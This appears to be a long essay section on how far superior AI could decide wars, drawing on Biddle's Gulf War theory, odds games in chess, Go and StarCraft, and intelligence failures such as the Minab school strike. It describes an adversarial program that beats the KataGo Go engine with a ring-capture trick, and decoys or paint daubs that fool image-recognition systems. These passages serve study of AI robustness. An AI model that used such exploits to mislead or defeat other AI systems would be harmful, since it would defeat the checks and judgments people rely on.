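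### The 1997 replies

Four analysts disputed the argument in the journal *International Security*. Biddle's reply describes their claims in some detail, though from an opponent's point of view.

Daryl Press argued that either the Coalition's weapons or its skill alone would have been enough to produce the one-sided result. As evidence for skill, he cited the Burqan oil field, where poorly equipped Marines defeated an Iraqi counterattack without loss. His evidence for technology was Wadi Al Batin, where American tanks fought at short range and Iraqi shells failed to pierce their frontal armour.

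Biddle replied that Burqan was unlike most of the war, which consisted of attacks on prepared positions. The Marines at Burqan were defending, or striking Iraqis who were on the move, and skilled defenders have often repelled attacks with few losses. His answer on Wadi Al Batin is stronger. At least 76 Iraqi T-72s, firing from stationary positions at exposed targets at very close range, scored between four and about 11 hits. They still destroyed four M1A1s by hitting them where the armour is thinner. In the Second World War, 70% of German hits on American Sherman tanks struck the side or rear, so a competent defender would probably have found many more such shots. Even if the tanks had been invulnerable, the Bradleys and other light vehicles would still have been exposed.

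Still, Press may well be right that either skill or better weapons would have been enough for the Coalition to win easily. Biddle asks a different question, which is why it won with a tenth of the losses of the most successful earlier attackers, and that seems to have required both. On Press's account, a skilled army facing Iraq in 1991 had already passed the point where better weapons changed the outcome, while on Biddle's, the weapons still greatly reduced how many of its soldiers died.

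Thomas Keaney, who had helped write the Air Force's survey of the war, gave most of the credit to air power. In his view, bombing had left the Iraqis unable to move, receive reinforcements or coordinate, and 73 Easting was an unusual case of Iraqi troops massed for defence. Biddle answered that the Iraqis had been almost as inept in the 1980s against Iran, whose air force was negligible by comparison. 73 Easting, which involved about 100 of the blocking force's 1,200 vehicles, was also typical of the fighting against that force.

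Another of Keaney's objections applies to AI. He argued that military revolutions tend to come from new kinds of weapons attacking different kinds of targets, as submarines attacked surface ships, so a simulation of tanks against tanks is biased against finding one. Biddle replied that different kinds of weapons have always fought each other and that the theory also covers air power. This defends the theory but not the experiments, which could only vary weapons that existed in 1991.

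Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts proposed that the Coalition won because it understood the battlefield better and coped better with friction. Biddle found this too vague to test, and noted that their two examples fit it poorly, because the Iraqis surprised the Coalition at both Burqan and the Saudi town of Khafji and still lost badly. He agreed that accurate perception is important, but treated it as something that skilled people with good equipment achieve.

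Mahnken and Watts also said that nothing in the Gulf War could rule out a later technological revolution. Biddle's original article had already conceded that future weapons might change battle enough to invalidate its conclusions. The dispute was over the burden of proof, which Biddle thought fell on those who predict a revolution. He also thought the Gulf War was weaker evidence for one than they supposed.

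### Iraq again, and Ukraine

The United States fought Iraq again in 2003 with much better sensors and networks and a smaller force. If better information explained the 1991 result, these improvements should have mattered a great deal. The largest Iraqi counterattack came on 3 April, near a bridge over the Euphrates about 30 kilometres from Baghdad. In theory the American troops should have known its size well in advance, but as MIT Technology Review (2004) reports, the technology "fell far short of expectations". The Americans still won the battle. Biddle's studies of the 2003 war concluded, much like the work on 1991, that Iraqi incompetence had let the invaders' technology work at close to its full effect.

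Biddle has argued that the same theory explains why cheap drones, satellite images and precise rockets did not make attacks in Ukraine uniformly easy or uniformly hopeless. Ukraine broke through quickly near Kharkiv in September 2022, where the Russian line was thin and had few reserves behind it. It made little progress in the south in the summer of 2023 against deep, well-prepared defences. The two offensives took place within a year of each other, so new technology alone can't account for the difference. Drones have improved a great deal since then, and we can't tell from two offensives how well a prepared defence will hold up against them.

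### Is the Gulf War a precedent for superintelligence?

In "The Free World Must Prevail", an essay in *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner attributes the Coalition's one-sided victory to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He writes that Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, that the Coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery, and that attackers normally need three to five times the numbers of dug-in defenders. Yet the Coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could have the same effect, because AI would compress decades of weapons research into that time.

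Some of the facts are less certain than the essay suggests. Mueller found that Iraq's army ranked sixth at best, even counting reservists, many of whom never turned up. If 183,000 Iraqis remained when the ground war began, the Coalition's peak strength was more than four times as large. This comparison is crude because many Coalition troops were in support roles or far from the front, but it does not show that the attackers barely matched the defenders in number.

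A bigger problem for the causal claim is that Biddle suspected the result would have been "quite similar" if the Iraqis had owned American equipment and used it as badly as they used their own. If that is right, the war was one-sided because weapons had become good enough for a skilled army to punish every mistake, not because one side had a lead in technology. The same lead would have helped much less against a skilled opponent.

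Yet Biddle's theory undermines Aschenbrenner's example more than his conclusion. Biddle also wrote that gross inferiority in weapons would be disabling in any era, and that an American force with 1991 weapons should not expect to rout an Iraqi army from 2091. Aschenbrenner imagines AI producing a century of military progress in less than a decade. If it did, and if the leader could build the resulting weapons in time, the result would be the kind of gap that Biddle accepts skill cannot close. The Gulf War doesn't show whether that will happen. It is evidence about a gap of a few decades between two armies that both had tanks, guns and aircraft, where the effect of technology depended heavily on the skill of the soldiers facing it.

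### Who gains when AI finds mistakes?

Biddle's theory suggests that AI should make an army's mistakes more damaging. Software that checks every image from every drone would detect a badly hidden vehicle sooner than a tired analyst would, and could pass its position to a gun within seconds. A weak army would then suffer even more than Iraq's did. But the attacker's gains depend on how many mistakes the defender makes, and the defender can use AI too.

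Suppose 80 of a brigade's 100 vehicles are exposed in some way, and the attacker finds and destroys half of those 80, or 40 vehicles. Better AI that raises the share to 90% brings the total to 72, and even perfect AI could add only eight more. Now suppose the defender uses AI to inspect its own positions from above and tell crews which vehicles are visible, reducing the number exposed to 20. The attacker with the 90% system now destroys 18 vehicles, fewer than the 40 it destroyed with the worse system when 80 were exposed.

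Several of the Iraqi errors look like ones AI could help prevent. A planning assistant could tell an engineer how deep to dig, flag that no scout had reported for an hour, or remind a commander to request artillery. This would help poorly trained armies most, since they make the most mistakes, and it might narrow the gap that advanced weapons have widened. Automatic aiming could similarly help bad gunners.

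There are reasons to doubt that it would narrow the gap much. Biddle found that partial improvement helps little, so a brigade that digs in perfectly but cannot maintain its tanks or coordinate its artillery would still be vulnerable. Advice also has to reach frightened soldiers, who must trust it and have practised acting on it. The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) argues that AI and autonomous weapons will make human skill matter more, and notes that lessons drawn from the war often omit training. A Chinese military encyclopedia, for example, lists control of the electromagnetic spectrum, air attack and logistics, but not the Coalition's superior military skill.

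Which side gains more from AI probably depends on whether good hiding keeps working. For most of the twentieth century, weapons improved much faster at destroying massed armour in the open than at finding scattered troops under cover, and Biddle's theory relies on that difference. A careful defender can remove most of AI's value if it mainly helps armies find exposed targets, but if it can find well-hidden ones, even a defender who does everything right can lose.

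---

This note is for the editor and isn't part of the section. I left out the exact vehicle-loss figures you listed for the 73 Easting simulations because they appear to come from Biddle's 1996 article. According to your provenance note, the search for that article was refused, with an instruction to go on without it. The table instead uses the relative results from Biddle's 1997 reply and the background material. The remarks on Biddle's later work on 2003 and Ukraine come from general knowledge, not the supplied pages, and need checking.

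## What do games show about the power of superhuman play?

Researchers can use board games to measure how much material superhuman play is worth. A computer that plays far better than any human can start the game without one of its pieces, against an opponent who is trying to win. Nobody can refight a real battle with the same weapons and better soldiers, except in a simulation that may be wrong.

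### Ratings and draws in chess

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. The difference between two ratings predicts the score, with a draw counting as half a win:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

Chess players with equal Elo ratings should each score 50%. A 200-point lead raises the stronger player's expected score to 76%, and a 400-point lead makes that player ten times as likely to win as the opponent, according to Chance's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*. A player must reach a rating of 2500 at some point to become a grandmaster, and the best humans are rated about 2800.

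This is the formula from the invented war between Blue and Red, written on a different scale. A lead of 120 points corresponds to twice the opponent's capability. Ratings therefore measure relative advantage and can't show how close a player is to perfect play.

The share of games drawn is a better indication of how close play is to perfect. Most experts think chess would end in a draw if both sides played perfectly, so near-perfect players should nearly always draw. In a test posted in the forum thread *HERT book is drawish*, the 2020 version of Stockfish, the leading chess program, played 500 games against a copy of itself from balanced openings and drew 71%. A 2024 version drew 94%. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that about 98% of games are now drawn in many tournaments of correspondence chess, where players can consult such programs and think for days.

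Correspondence chess may be the clearest real example of a sufficiency point. Once both players have a good enough program, a better one hardly ever changes the result.

But this depends on starting from a balanced position, and wars rarely start from one. In *Unbalanced Human Openings 2024*, Pohl matched Stockfish 16 against Torch, another top program. From one set of balanced openings, 92% of the games were draws and Stockfish's measured lead was 15 rating points. From openings that gave White a clear advantage, only 43% were draws and the lead grew to 92 points. Stockfish was better at winning good positions and saving bad ones, but most of that difference didn't show in the balanced games. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that Stockfish beat Reckless, a newcomer, 59–41 in the 2026 final of the main computer championship, which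 also uses unbalanced openings.

The rules matter too, because two excellent players will draw only if the game gives the defender enough ways to avoid losing. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) had a self-taught program play itself under different rules. With a minute per move, White scored 50.8% in ordinary chess and 54% when pawns could advance two squares from anywhere on the board.

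### Winning without a queen

Chess programs have far more room to improve when playing against people. Some versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program, are trained to play with a piece missing, which chess players call giving odds. Before 2023, even the top programs could not consistently beat players rated above 2000 at such odds, according to *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025). Leela now beats some of the world's best players this way, at least in fast games.

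Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest fast players in the world. Fabiano Caruana's result is from the thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, and Aleksandr Lenderman's is from Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024). The other rook results are from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025).

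| Leela plays without | Opponent | Time for each player | Score, Leela first |
|---|---|---|---|
| a knight | Nakamura | blitz (a few minutes) | 14–2 |
| a knight | Caruana | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 8.5–0.5 |
| a knight | Lenderman, a grandmaster | 15 minutes + 10 seconds a move | 15–3 |
| a rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 9.5–4.5 |
| a rook | grandmasters in the world top 50 | mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 44.5–14.5 |
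| a rook | 17 players with an average rating of 2166 | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 22–9 |
| a queen | Nakamura | bullet (even faster than blitz) | drawn match |

Leela does much worse at a handicap when its opponents have more time to think. Playing without a rook, it performed at a rating of about 2909 in blitz but only 2321 in slow games, although it moved at blitz speed in both. From these results, the project estimates that in slow chess an international master (rated about 2400) would break even with an extra rook, and a strong grandmaster (about 2600) with an extra knight. The best humans should therefore beat Leela at either handicap in slow games.

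Superhuman play also has a limit in fast games. In a 2026 challenge, the chess engine Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's top blitz players, won 20 to 14 and was the only entrant to come out ahead, though several other grandmasters tried.

These handicaps are much smaller than the two-to-one disadvantage in the Lanchester examples. By the traditional count, a queen is worth nine points, a rook five, a knight or bishop three and a pawn one, so each side starts with 39 points besides the king. When Leela plays without its queen, it has 30 points against its opponent's 39. The traditional values fit the opening poorly, but no reasonable values would make a queen worth half of a side's total.

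In the slow games, no player beat Leela with an accuracy score below 97%, as measured by Stockfish, and some lost with scores of 90 to 92%. Leela kept the position complicated until its opponent made a serious error, then usually won as the opponent made further small errors. This resembles Biddle's account of the 1991 Gulf War, in which the stronger side's advantage depended on how many mistakes the other side made.

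### When more calculation makes play worse

Joshi's experiments show that extra computing doesn't always help the side with less material. A chess program searches possible continuations and normally assumes that its opponent will find the best replies. If the program starts without a queen, a deeper search mostly confirms that every line loses, so it stops choosing the difficult positions in which a person would probably go wrong.

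Joshi changed the search so that it stopped improving the opponent's predicted replies after a set amount of calculation. The program could then look further ahead for itself while still expecting mistakes from its opponent. The original and changed programs both played without a queen against the same opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with a fallible opponent assumed |
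|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With the ordinary search, returns peaked at about 800 positions and then turned negative because of a wrong assumption about the opponent. The peak disappeared once Joshi corrected that assumption, so a test of the ordinary search alone would have suggested a limit that wasn't there. Apparent ceilings on military AI could have similar causes. But moves that exploit a weak opponent can be bad against a strong one, so an army that plans around enemy mistakes takes a risk if it misjudges the enemy.

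### The Go program that loses to a bad player

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory and capture enemy stones. A weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, called handicap stones. In 2018 Fine Art, a program by the Chinese company Tencent, gave two handicap stones to Ke Jie, then one of the world's best players, and won. But *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) says that a professional who received nine would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or AI.

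Yet one of the researchers gave a top-ranked bot running KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, a nine-stone head start and still beat it, using a strategy from a program they had trained solely to defeat KataGo.

The attacking program trained by playing many games against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could query the copy's response to any position but could not see its internal workings. It first learned to get KataGo to end games too early. When the researchers blocked that, it learned to get KataGo to build a ring of stones, which the attacker then surrounded and captured. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

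The ring attack won 97% of games against KataGo when KataGo was set to play well above the best human level. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the attack still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

The attacker is otherwise a poor player. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to amateurs. Elo ratings put all players on a single scale, so they cannot represent a cycle like this. A military AI with an excellent average record could likewise lose to an opponent that is worse at nearly everything.

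KataGo's developers added examples of the attack to its training, and the original attacker stopped winning. Further training of the attacker produced a variant that won 47% of games against the updated program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences against new attackers in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

| Defence | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
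|---|---|---|
| More examples of attacks in KataGo's training | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternately training attacker and defender | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did help. Against the program trained for nine rounds, another new attacker won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Stopping any one known attack also took little computing. In the nine-round contest, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. Even so, the researchers always found a new attack that worked, often with a small fraction of the computing used to train the defender. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still cites these attacks as evidence that superhuman Go programs have flaws.

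An enemy would not usually get unlimited practice against a frozen copy of an army's software. Without that practice, the attacker won only 6% of games against one other superhuman program and 3.5% against another. But the researcher who beat the KataGo bot had learned the method from game records, and other people later used it against several more programs. Captured drones could also give an enemy that practice. Since every copy of a program has the same weaknesses, a trick that works against one drone may work against every drone running the same program.

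### Hidden information and speed in StarCraft II

In StarCraft II, a video game about war in space, players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. They see only the areas near their own units, while chess and Go players can see the whole board.

In December 2018, DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professional StarCraft II players 5–0 each. Part of its advantage was physical, because it could view everything visible to its units at once and, in some fights, gave orders faster and more precisely than human hands can. A version that had to move a camera around the map later lost a live game to one of the same professionals, Grzegorz Komincz. He kept threatening AlphaStar's base with a small airborne force, and AlphaStar repeatedly pulled its main army back to defend.

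DeepMind then limited how fast AlphaStar could act and trained it against a league of opponents, some of which were trained only to expose its weaknesses. In 2019 it reached Grandmaster level, above 99.8% of ranked human players. Hidden information therefore did not prevent very strong play, although this version was not clearly better than the best professionals. AlphaStar had also trained against every type of unit the enemy could build.

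### From simulated dogfights to real aircraft

Air combat is the military task most like these games. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16s armed only with guns. The winning program, from the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 without being hit.

The simulation favoured the software. It gave the program the enemy's exact position, which a real aircraft would have to estimate from its sensors. The program also made head-on gun attacks, which Air Force training rules forbid because of the danger of collision. Software may have a real advantage in such attacks because no pilot's life is at risk, but an air force would still have to replace any aircraft it lost in a collision.

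In September 2023 an AI-controlled X-62A, a modified F-16, flew real dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within about 600 metres of each other at closing speeds of up to 1,900 km/h. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A did not need to take over, but the Air Force did not publish who won. Across 21 test flights, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of the aircraft's software, which suggests that it takes a lot of work to make an AI pilot that performs well in simulation safe in a real aircraft.

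Fighter jets now more often engage each other with long-range missiles. In May and June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab ran three tests of an AI agent in this kind of combat. The agent, Centaur, developed by the German company Helsing, manoeuvred a Gripen E and cued the pilot to fire. In the last test, the opponent was another real Gripen. In December 2025, an uncrewed MQ-28 Ghost Bat, working with two crewed aircraft, destroyed a target drone with a missile over Australia.

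These flights show that AI can control real fighters and that uncrewed aircraft can use real missiles. They don't yet show how far AI surpasses a good pilot. Measuring that would take many scored fights against skilled opponents, with jamming, decoys and imperfect sensors.

### What carries over to war

The contrast between drawn computer games and lopsided odds games probably does carry over to war, because it doesn't depend on the details of chess. Better play works by exploiting mistakes, so it gains little when both sides make almost none but can make up for missing material when the opponent makes many. Human armies make far more mistakes than a grandmaster with an extra rook, so current commanders are probably a long way from the point where better decisions stop helping.

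The size of a chess handicap can't be converted into military forces, because no number of tanks is equivalent to a knight. The chess engine Leela also has full control over its remaining pieces, whereas a general's orders may arrive late or reach a unit that is out of fuel.

Games also have fixed rules, which let programs practise on a scale that no army can match. AlphaZero, the program in the study of chess rules, learned chess by playing 44 million games against itself, all under the real rules. An AI commander would have to practise mostly in simulations, which can be inaccurate. An AI trained in the uncorrected simulation of 73 Easting, where Iraqi tank guns were far too deadly, would have learned to be too cautious around them.

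The goal of a game is also known in advance. Checkmate ends a chess game, but a government that loses its capital may keep fighting, and the winner may want something it can't get by winning battles.

Games can also understate what AI could do because their rules are fixed. Chess programs may have almost nothing left to gain from balanced positions, but they can't add pieces during the game or invent new ones. StarCraft players can build more units, but only the types its designers provided. In war, an AI that designs better drones or speeds up a factory improves its side's forces as well as how well that side uses them.

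## Can better AI see through the fog of war?

Unlike a chess program, which can see every piece on the board, a general may not know where the enemy is, whether a report is true or what the enemy will do tomorrow. This may be because nobody collected the data, the data is out of date, the enemy faked it, or events depend on details too small for anyone to measure. Better AI helps with all four problems, but by very different amounts.

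### Data that nobody has collected

In 1962 the United States stopped flying U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days because officials disagreed about the dangers of the flights. *Myth of the AI Oracle* (Brenner, 2026) describes how CIA analysts, without photographs, wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had not put offensive missiles on the island, because it had never done anything like that before. Brenner, who once headed US counterintelligence policy, thinks an AI system trained only on historical data would be inclined to make the same error.

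Better analysis can partly make up for missing data. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a shed holds missiles and a 90% chance that it holds farm machinery. A guarded convoy then arrives at night, which is nine times as likely if the shed holds missiles. The analyst should raise the chance of missiles to 50%. An analyst who overlooks the convoy, or doesn't realise that it matters, stays at 10%. But if the only evidence is a photograph of a closed roof, which would look the same either way, even a perfect analyst has to stay at 10%. A fixed set of data therefore limits how much better analysis can help, and only collecting more data can raise that limit.

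Intentions are especially hard to collect data on because they may exist only in a leader's head. Hughes describes a RAND wargame in which human players withdrew forces to calm a crisis, and the machines tended to treat the withdrawal as an advantage to pursue. Those machines were far simpler than today's models, so the game is weak evidence about current AI. Still, troop movements alone may not reveal whether a withdrawal is an attempt to calm a crisis or an opening to exploit.

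At other times the evidence exists and people reject it. In 1973 the head of Israel's military intelligence was certain that Egypt would not risk crossing the Suez Canal, despite ample evidence that it intended to. In 1941 senior American officers refused to run a wargame of an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought it too improbable. Brenner argues that AI cannot solve problems like these. That seems too pessimistic about the wargame, because a staff that can easily run thousands of scenarios has less reason to leave out the improbable ones. The Israeli failure would be harder for AI to prevent, since the intelligence chief would have had to trust the AI over his own judgment.

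### Old data and the strike at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Iranian state media said 168 children and 14 adults were killed, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. Other estimates put the number of children killed closer to 120.

The building had once been part of a neighbouring naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's paramilitary force. Satellite images discussed by Just Security show that it became physically separate between 2013 and 2016, with its own fence, bright paint and playgrounds. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency still listed it as a military target. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible, and that old targeting data might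 have led to the mistake. Sources gave Reuters (2026) and The Washington Post (2026) similar accounts.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019. The analyst recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

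The images used for the strike were reportedly seven years old. If so, even images that old should have shown the school's fence, so the outdated label may have done more harm than the age of the images.

The part AI played is less clear. On the first day of the war, the Maven Smart System, a Palantir targeting platform that included Anthropic's Claude model, suggested about 1,000 targets. The published accounts do not establish that AI selected the school. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people working with old information. In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review saw overreliance on AI as a contributing cause, alongside flawed intelligence, old images and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises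 those findings, but its headline goes further than they do. The Semafor and Bloomberg accounts could both be partly right, because software that passes on an old label quickly may leave people less time to question it.

More seriously, three sources alleged to CNN that the military's own targeting software had carried repeated alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that officials bypassed them for "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). On 13 July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release its findings on the strike, which it had not yet published (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). Three days later, CNN reported that commanders had not yet ordered the intelligence review that normally follows such a strike (*US military hasn’t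 conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, 2026).

If these accounts are broadly right, a more intelligent system that could read only the target database would have helped little. A much simpler program could have caught the error by comparing a new satellite image with an old one, or by checking the location against a public map. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts now want automatic checks like these.

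Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the buildings on a target list change use each year. After seven years without an update, about 68 of every 1,000 entries are wrong. If someone checks every entry in the month before a strike, about one is wrong. Cleverer analysis of the old list cannot produce that improvement, but a capable AI could make checking every entry much less work.

### Decoys and false signals

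A recent image can still mislead if the enemy has staged what it shows. RAND's advice to use AI for deception runs against the common expectation that AI will make the battlefield transparent. Heitzenrater and colleagues think the US military might have to change important parts of its traditional way of operating to benefit fully from AI.

Edward Geist, a member of the RAND team, had taken a similar view several years before in *Military Deception*. Geist and Blumenthal (2019) wrote that American planners had wanted an all-seeing view of the battlefield for decades, but that "technologies of misdirection are winning". An Australian defence paper, *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles*, gives one reason, which is that various tricks can fool AI, even though it finds objects in a cluttered scene better and much faster than people do.

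Machines can also run the deception. Placing an inflatable tank in a field is easy, but keeping a whole false brigade convincing takes a lot of work, because its vehicles have to move, its radios have to transmit, and everything has to fit what the enemy saw yesterday. Software could coordinate thousands of such details and change them when the enemy seems suspicious. Hughes expects AI to make deception more sophisticated, more common and cheaper. An enemy could also use AI to make harmless things look like targets. In one experiment, engineers added a few daubs of paint to a small turtle, and an image-recognition program consistently identified it as a rifle.

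Suppose Red has 20 missile launchers and 180 decoys. Blue fires one missile at each object its software identifies as a launcher, and every missile hits. At first the software picks out 90% of the launchers but also mistakes 10% of the decoys for launchers. Blue then improves the software until it picks out 99% of the launchers and mistakes only 1% of the decoys. Finally, Red improves its decoys until the new software mistakes half of them for launchers.

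| Situation | Launchers hit | Decoys hit | Missiles fired per launcher hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original software, original decoys | 18 | 18 | 2 |
| Better software, original decoys | about 20 | about 2 | 1.1 |
| Better software, better decoys | about 20 | 90 | 5.5 |

Blue's better software almost eliminates wasted missiles until Red responds. After that, Blue wastes more than it did with the original software. Red can also disguise real launchers as decoys, so that Blue leaves them alone.

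However, good decoys can be expensive. An inflatable launcher may fool a camera but not a radar or a heat sensor, and if Blue's AI combines data from all three, Red has to imitate more of the real launcher. If a convincing decoy eventually costs as much as a launcher, Red might as well buy launchers. Improving Blue's AI is therefore useful even if Red can always build a decoy that fools it. The contest has no obvious sufficiency point, because either side falls behind if it stops improving.

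### Small errors that grow

Even accurate, current data may not be enough to predict what will happen next week. The nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell called a system unstable if an infinitely small difference in its present state can make a finite difference to its future state. Mathematicians now call this sensitivity to initial conditions. Beyerchen (1992) argued in *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity and the Unpredictability of War* that Clausewitz understood war in much this way long before the mathematics existed.

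In a linear system, twice the effort has twice the effect, and an analyst can study the parts separately and add up the results. Beyerchen argues that neither is true of war. A lost message can decide a battle, and a large bombardment may change almost nothing. Clausewitz compared a theory of war to an object suspended between three magnets, which stood for passion, chance and policy. Beyerchen notes that a pendulum swinging over three real magnets follows an irregular path, and that it soon follows a different path if it is released again from almost the same place.

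Jeffrey Heninger calculates how severe this limit can be in AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each of radius R, with gaps of length L between them. Suppose a prediction of the ball's path is wrong by a tiny distance when the ball reaches a disk. Because the disk is curved, the ball hits a surface tilted at a slightly different angle from the predicted one, and the bounce doubles that difference. The two paths then spread apart as the ball crosses the gap, so that

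error at the next disk ≥ (2L / R) × error at this disk

If the disks have a radius of 2 cm and gaps of 5 cm between them, the error grows at least fivefold with each bounce. An error the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, reaches 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should hit the next disk in the centre might miss it. Quantum mechanics limits how exactly anyone can measure the ball's starting state, so no intelligence, however great, can predict its path beyond about 12 bounces.

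Nobody knows how fast prediction errors grow in a war, and the rate must differ between events. Suppose the error in an enemy column's predicted position grows tenfold each day, and the prediction becomes useless when the error reaches 10 km.

| Error in the first measurement | Days until the prediction is useless |
|---|---|
| 100 m | 2 |
| 10 m | 3 |
| 1 m | 4 |
| 10 cm | 5 |

Measuring a hundred times more precisely, to within 10 cm instead of 10 m, extends the forecast by only two days, so returns to precision diminish sharply. A smarter system can also remove errors that come from a bad model of how columns move, but it cannot slow the growth of the errors that remain. The two extra days may still matter a great deal, since an army with five days' warning has time to do things that an army with three does not.

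Much of war is also more predictable than pinball. Nobody can predict which truck in a convoy of 100 will break down, but a good planner can estimate how many will, and how much fuel the rest will need. Similarly, forecasters know that January will be colder than July, although they cannot predict the weather on a particular day six months ahead.

### When an opponent tosses a coin

Armies also differ from the weather because they react to forecasts. As Brenner puts it, carrying an umbrella won't keep it from raining, but governments adjust to each other's moves. If Red learns that Blue expects an attack in the north, Red can attack in the south.

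The simplest model of this problem is a game called matching pennies. Blue and Red each secretly choose heads or tails. Blue wins if the choices match, and Red wins if they differ. A clever Blue can exploit any pattern in Red's choices. But if Red chooses by tossing a fair coin, there is no pattern to find. Let p be the probability that Blue chooses heads:

P(Blue wins) = p × ½ + (1 − p) × ½ = ½

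The result is one half for any p, so a superintelligence would win no more often than a child. This supports Weisiger's claim that even a perfect intelligence would lose to an unpredictable opponent a significant part of the time.

Suppose Red must send each convoy by a northern or a southern road, and Blue must choose which road to watch. If Blue catches every convoy on the road it watches and none on the other, the game is matching pennies, and Red can get half its convoys through on average by tossing a coin to pick each convoy's road.

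But AI might give Blue better options as well as better guesses. Suppose the AI designs a faster drone that can wait by the northern road and still catch half of the convoys on the southern one. Because of the hills, a drone waiting by the southern road can't do the same for convoys on the northern one.

| Blue's chance of catching a convoy | Convoy goes north | Convoy goes south |
|---|---|---|
| Blue waits in the north | 100% | 50% |
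| Blue waits in the south | 0% | 100% |

If Red keeps tossing a fair coin, Blue can catch 75% of the convoys by always waiting in the north. Red's best response is to choose at random but take the southern road two times out of three, which limits Blue to 67%. Blue now wins that often even though Red is as unpredictable as it can usefully be and Blue is no better at guessing than before.

The coin also protects Red only until the convoy leaves. If Blue can see which road the trucks have taken and still reach them in time, it catches all of them. Randomising also means sometimes taking the worse road, and so arriving late or losing trucks to bad bridges. The argument from matching pennies is strongest when the options are about equally good and the other side has to commit before it can see the choice. It limits the value of guessing, but not the value of better weapons, sensors or positions.

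### AI against professional forecasters

Forecasting contests provide some evidence on how far AI can predict real events. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of AI bots with ten professional forecasters, whom it chooses for their records on the site. The questions have included how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and what petrol would cost in a given month. For a yes-or-no question where the answer turns out to be yes, the bots' score is

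100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A score of 0 means both teams did equally well. A score of −20 means the bots gave the right answer a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did, for example 57% instead of 70%.

| Period | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
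| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In the latest score, published in December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the professionals' remaining lead over the bots was far too small to distinguish from chance. But four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

Results from a separate benchmark are similar. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The comparison is less direct, because the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has had to extrapolate from them. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that the best language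 models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, published in August, de Neufville (2026) judged that AI was now close.

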